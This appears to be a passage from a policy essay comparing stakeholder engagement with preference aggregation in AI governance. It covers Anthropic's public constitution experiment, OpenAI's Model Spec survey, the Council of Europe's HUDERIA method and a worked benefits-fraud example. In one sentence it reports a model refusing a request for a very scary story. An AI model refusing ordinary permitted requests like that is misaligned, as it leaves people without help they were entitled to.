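Eller and Duval argue that even the phone surveys leave the provider with a lot of power. It writes the questions, selects the respondents and converts their answers into grades or colour codes for the client, mostly by methods outsiders cannot inspect. It answers to the client because the client pays it. It also deals with workers one at a time, bypassing the unions and local organisations through which they might bargain together.

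Eller and Duval draw on promotional and technical material, six industry events and 12 conversations with developers, companies and regulators. This evidence is informative about what the tools are designed to do, but it does not show whether workers value the surveys or whether companies that use them find more abuses than companies that hold meetings. They describe their three cases as indicative of a changing market, not as a complete survey of it.

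### When measuring engagement turns it into aggregation

These products show what can happen when a company wants engagement that is cheap to carry out and easy to document. If 300 workers each answer 20 fixed questions and a formula turns their answers into a score, the company has something very close to a preference profile and an aggregation rule, although the workers are reporting conditions more than preferences. The company also loses much of what a conversation could have added. For example, a benefits claimant could not explain her medical refunds by pressing buttons on a phone.

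The result is worse than open aggregation in one respect, because a provider that sells scores has a commercial reason to keep its formula secret. The company may then have neither the information a conversation would provide nor the transparency of a published rule.

Regulators can unintentionally push companies in the same direction. The 2026 amendment directs that standards for companies' sustainability reports prioritise quantitative information as far as possible. The easiest numbers to report about engagement are meetings held, people reached and average satisfaction. A company can hold more meetings and reach more people without listening to anybody, and the experiments on voice suggest that it can raise average satisfaction without giving anybody influence.

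Engagement can be specific enough for an outsider to check without being reduced to numbers. The developer could keep a log with one entry for each distinct concern, however many people raised it, along with its reply and any change to the specification. For example, an entry might record that a claimant had explained her refunds, and that the developer then tested the detector on similar claims and found that it wrongly paused 14% of them. The entry would also record that the developer stopped treating refunds as income as a result. A reader could judge whether this response was sensible, ask for the test results, and see which concerns had received no proper answer.

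A dishonest developer could leave awkward concerns out of the log, so participants should be able to see it and add to it. The developer would also have to protect them, since a detailed description of somebody's medical refunds might identify her, and fraudsters might learn from the test results. The developer could publish a shortened version and give the regulator the full one. But Harrison wants companies to disclose their due diligence completely, because those that write their own summaries tend to leave out important details, and points out that some extractive companies have published comprehensive reports despite working in a sensitive industry. A commitment to publish also needs to be binding before the work starts, because many of the consultants' clients changed their minds after reading the results.

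### Asking the participants

An outsider can test a company's account of a consultation most directly by asking the people who were there. An independent interviewer could choose participants at random and ask when they first heard about the system, what the company told them, whether they felt able to object and whether they received a reply. If the company says it sent everyone the detector's error rates but eight of ten participants say they never saw them, the outsider has important evidence against that claim without needing to know anyone's intentions.

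A few interviews can reveal a widespread problem. If a fifth of participants had felt unable to speak freely and were willing to admit it, ten random interviews would have an 89% chance of reaching at least one of them. The chance would fall to 40% if the problem affected only one participant in 20. The interviewer should therefore also seek out those most likely to have felt pressure, people who declined to attend, and people the company never invited. One of Harrison's consultants worked with communities so divided over a proposed mine that the two sides would not travel in the same vehicle. An interviewer who relied on one side's attendance list would have missed the other side's views.

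Participants can be wrong about what happened, and some may be angry because they lost the argument, not because the company ignored them. Others may praise a meeting out of fear or gratitude. Interviews are most useful for checking facts, such as whether a document arrived before the decision, and least useful for judging whether the company acted in good faith.

The interviewer's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays her. The directive requires independent verifiers to be objective and free from conflicts of interest and outside influence, but leaves companies to arrange the verification. A verifier who hopes for another contract is in much the same position as the consultants who lost work to cheaper competitors. It would be safer if the developer paid a fee to the supervisory authority and the authority appointed the interviewer. Authorities would need enough staff to do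 this, including people who know the industry and the countries concerned. Such staffing is also one of Harrison's main recommendations.

The same interviewer could test the aggregator's third claim by asking some survey respondents to explain their answers. If several disabled claimants say they thought 0.5% meant the error rate for disabled people, the developer would have to ask the question again, even if its median and proof were both correct.

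## How the two have been combined for AI

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each surveyed about 1,000 members of the public on how their models should behave. Neither specifically looked for the people its models could harm most. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a method for finding and involving such people. It is meant to assess harm, not to choose between competing preferences, so a developer could use it alongside a vote.

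### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models to follow a constitution, a list of principles that its employees had compiled. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in pilots without this filter had often submitted nonsense. The filter made the answers more usable, but it probably also excluded many people whom a chatbot could affect without their knowledge, such as benefits claimants whose letters an official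 uses a chatbot to summarise.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start, and participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training method could not put into practice, which left 275. One rejected statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, and another would have barred people with criminal records from using it. Participants could influence how the chatbot answered, but not who could use it or whether Anthropic released it.

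To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. It then multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement *s*:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its group-aware consensus (GAC) score is 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off by working down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They did this because they thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training, not because they had judged how much agreement a principle needs. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

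Multiplying the shares protects an opinion group even if it is much smaller than the other one, but gives less protection to people scattered across both groups. If disabled people make up 10% of each group and all reject a statement that everybody else accepts, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes easily. They would have to make up about 15% of each group to block it.

Disabled people nevertheless gained something from the vote. The public's list includes a principle that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. None of the 21 examples had suggested this, and Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention it. But an example about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities is missing from the final list, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why. They do say that two opposing statements, one putting the common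 good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first, failed because the groups disagreed. A consensus rule will tend to drop questions about whose interests come first, which a severity ranking is meant to answer.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The paper reports a barely significant advantage for Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, while Anthropic's earlier blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

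Public input therefore changed the model without making it less capable, but the tests did not measure whether it followed each principle. Participants also may not have liked all the results. For example, one principle favours the least scary response, and the model refused a request for a very scary story. Participants had voted on the principles without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing such examples in future.

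Anthropic considered recruiting through organisations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided that a representative sample was a reasonable and manageable first step. A representative sample is better suited to studying what the public wants than to finding people the model might harm. The researchers also chose not to compare answers across demographic groups, partly to protect privacy, so their results do not show whether the people most exposed to bias wanted something different.

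Anthropic's December 2023 policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says developers could tailor the method to specific communities. This would bring it closer to due diligence if they chose communities that their models put at risk. The researchers have also published their anonymised data and code, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a survey of roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

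Without reading OpenAI's Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

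The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it may seem, because it compares participants' rankings with those based on one model's interpretation of the Spec, which leaves a lot open. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which could have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of what the Spec required.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But a researcher cannot read the answers of a much larger group with the same care.

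The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. According to LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that its reviewers considered dangers such as mass manipulation, which someone judging one reply at a time would probably overlook.

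That is a good reason not to follow a survey mechanically, but it also means no fixed rule connected the answers to the outcome. OpenAI published its data, but outsiders cannot use them to work out which amendments should have passed, as they could with the scores in Anthropic's experiment. Although OpenAI's survey was large and quantitative, it was closer to a corporate consultation than to a vote. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants and that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

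In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes asking people to rate criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, but they did not see each other's, so someone who noticed an overlooked harm could tell only the researchers. On Polis, that person could have raised it with all the other participants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

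### The surveys as engagement

Neither company presented its survey as human rights due diligence, so it would be unfair to call them failed attempts at it. The conditions for meaningful engagement still help show what a developer would have to add to such a survey.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way exchange | Participants voted on one another's statements but could not discuss them | Participants gave reasons, but OpenAI did not return to them with its proposals |
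| Timing | Before the experimental model's training | After OpenAI had written the Spec, but before it made the amendments |
| Information | Instructions and answers to common questions, without examples of the model's behaviour | Examples of replies, without the Spec itself |
| Responsiveness | The final list came from the votes, after moderation and editing | OpenAI adopted some changes and gave reasons for rejecting others |
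| People most at risk | Not specifically recruited | Not specifically recruited |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Some participants probably belonged to groups that chatbots can harm, but they had the same few minutes and the same buttons as everyone else. Huang and colleagues note that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognise it. A developer looking for guidance on reaching them could start with the Framework for Meaningful Engagement, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published in 2023 and the OECD cites in its AI guidance.

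### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's method is called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment. It began as a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, divide stakeholder engagement into five steps:

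1. The project team works out who is most likely to be affected, who is most vulnerable and who has the least influence.
2. Team members consider how their own backgrounds differ from those of affected people, and whose views they are missing.
3. They decide what the engagement is for and how much influence participants will have.
4. They choose methods that suit the participants, with help such as childcare or transport where necessary.
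5. They take their findings back to participants, revise them, and repeat this throughout the system's design, development and use.

For the third step, the proposal describes four levels of participation: inform, consult, partner and empower. An online survey reaches only "consult", because people answer questions someone else chose. A citizens' jury can reach "empower", where participants help set the agenda and make the decisions. A team that decides it needs a higher level cannot substitute a method from a lower one. Leslie and colleagues introduced this rule because they worried about cosmetic engagement, which makes a project look legitimate without giving anyone a substantial role.

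Participants then help judge how severe each harm would be. One question is about exposure, the proportion of a group that the system would harm. Answering this would have shown how badly the 5% limit on wrongful pauses could affect disabled claimants. The team and the rightsholders also work together to write the plan for dealing with harm, which goes further than Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles. They should first try to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and turn to compensation only when other measures are impossible or ineffective.

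The version that governments adopted, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HUDERIA, 2024), is less demanding and has no legal effect. Its outline recommends engagement "as appropriate", mainly to gather information about affected people and to check the team's ideas about harms and remedies. Organisations may reorder the steps or use only some of them, so they could apply parts of HUDERIA without talking to anyone at risk. The Council's treaty on AI obliges the countries that join it to ensure that risks and impacts are managed, but they can use other methods.

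The Council has been testing whether the method is practical. Slides from its July 2024 webinar mention a pilot programme (Council of Europe, 2024). After adopting the method, the Council invited 20 to 25 technical experts to Strasbourg to give feedback (Council of Europe, *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*). Participants at a later meeting discussed complaints channels, an online tool and the needs of private companies. Feedback from developers can show whether they can follow the steps, but the Council would also have to ask affected people to learn whether the steps give them any influence.

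### A combined procedure

These efforts suggest using engagement to identify the harms, the options and the minimum rights protections, then using aggregation to choose among the options that meet those protections. Complaints would reopen the choice. The benefits agency example illustrates how this might work.

The agency would first ask whether to use a fraud detector at all. Bachmann and colleagues treat this as the first collective decision in any AI project, because the best solution may not involve technology.

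If the agency still wanted a detector, it would talk to the claimants most at risk and turn what they say into requirements. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes a way to do this. Designers start with a value, such as privacy, and ask stakeholders what it means in a particular setting. Stakeholders might answer that people should be able to consent to the use of their data. Designers then turn this into a requirement, for example that the system may use a person's data only after that person has explicitly agreed.

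For the agency, the value could be an adequate standard of living. Claimants might say this means nobody should go without food because of a mistake. The requirements could be the 1% floor for every group and continued payments during a staff review. None of these steps is a logical deduction, so claimants need to be able to challenge each one. If the agency proposed stopping payments during a two-day review, a claimant could point out that her food money would run out on the first day.

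Before any vote, the agency would show claimants the final list of options and floors, and publish the aggregation rule and any weights. The survey might then decide very little. Suppose the agency offers limits of 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. The taxpayers, who wanted 5%, and the claimants who wanted 2% all choose 1%. The median is 1%, so whoever set the floor has in effect chosen the limit.

A vote is more useful for choices that the floor leaves open. Suppose two detectors both meet the 1% limit and keep payments going during a review. One catches 50% of fraud but requires claimants to send bank statements every month, while the other catches 40% and requires them once a year. The choice involves public money, privacy and inconvenience for many people, but neither option should leave anyone unable to pay the rent. It seems reasonable to settle the choice by survey, perhaps giving extra weight to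 the claimants who would have to send the statements.

Once the detector is in use, the agency needs to know when complaints should reopen the decision. If disabled people make 2,000 legitimate claims a year, the 1% limit allows 20 wrongful pauses. If only a quarter of those affected complain, those 20 pauses would produce about five valid complaints, so the agency should investigate at that point. A single complaint should be enough if it describes a serious harm that nobody considered when setting the floors or voting. A complaint about something voters knew and accepted, such as the monthly bank statements, could usually wait for the next survey.

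### Where the procedure could fail

All this takes money and time. The citizens' juries that Leslie and colleagues describe have 12 to 24 members who meet for two to seven days, so the largest and longest would take 168 days of participants' time, and each jury also needs an independent facilitator. A national benefits agency could manage that, but a small company could not do it for every product. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* reduces the work by sorting systems at the start, so that those with little risk need less. But staff may do the sorting before they have heard from anyone at risk, and they might consider a detector harmless when somebody with irregular medical refunds would not.

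Developers also release new models faster than they can consult people about them. OpenAI generated the replies in its survey before it changed its approach to safety training, so they did not reflect its models' current behaviour when it published the results. But a limit on wrongful pauses can stay the same when the detector changes, and the developer only has to test whether the new version meets it. The developer needs to consult claimants again when the system can do something new, such as reading their messages, or starts to affect different people.

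A global user base is harder to deal with. Outside the United States, OpenAI's survey averaged about 37 participants per country. Even a random sample of 37 people has a 47% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and the requirement to read English would exclude many more people. The OECD accepts that very large companies may have to engage people at a more general level.

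A chatbot developer could organise consultation by type of harm instead of by country. For instance, it could talk to people in several countries who have used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and to the organisations that support them. An agency that used the same chatbot to handle benefits would consult its own claimants. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with technical expertise could represent the wider public.

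Information can also get lost between the stages. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers merged and reworded what participants had written. At OpenAI, a researcher or a model inferred general rules from people's reactions to particular replies. The agency would face the same problem when it turned conversations into a list of options, and again when engineers turned the winning option into a formal specification. It could pay a few of the original claimants to review the ballot, the specification and the record of complaints, and give them the right to publish any objections. These reviewers would need an independent expert to explain the mathematics, and the agency should replace the reviewers regularly so they do not become too close to its staff.

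Even if every stage works well, a combined procedure could make a company's account of itself more convincing without changing who holds power. Researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety warned of "pluralism washing", meaning that technical methods for representing diverse views can distract from deeper problems of bias and power in AI, which they do not address. Huang and colleagues had a similar worry about their own experiment, which gave the public no say in how an AI company is run. A developer could hold excellent meetings and a fair vote about its chatbot's tone while deciding alone which governments to sell it to. An outsider should therefore check whether the procedure covered any decision that would have been expensive for the company to change.
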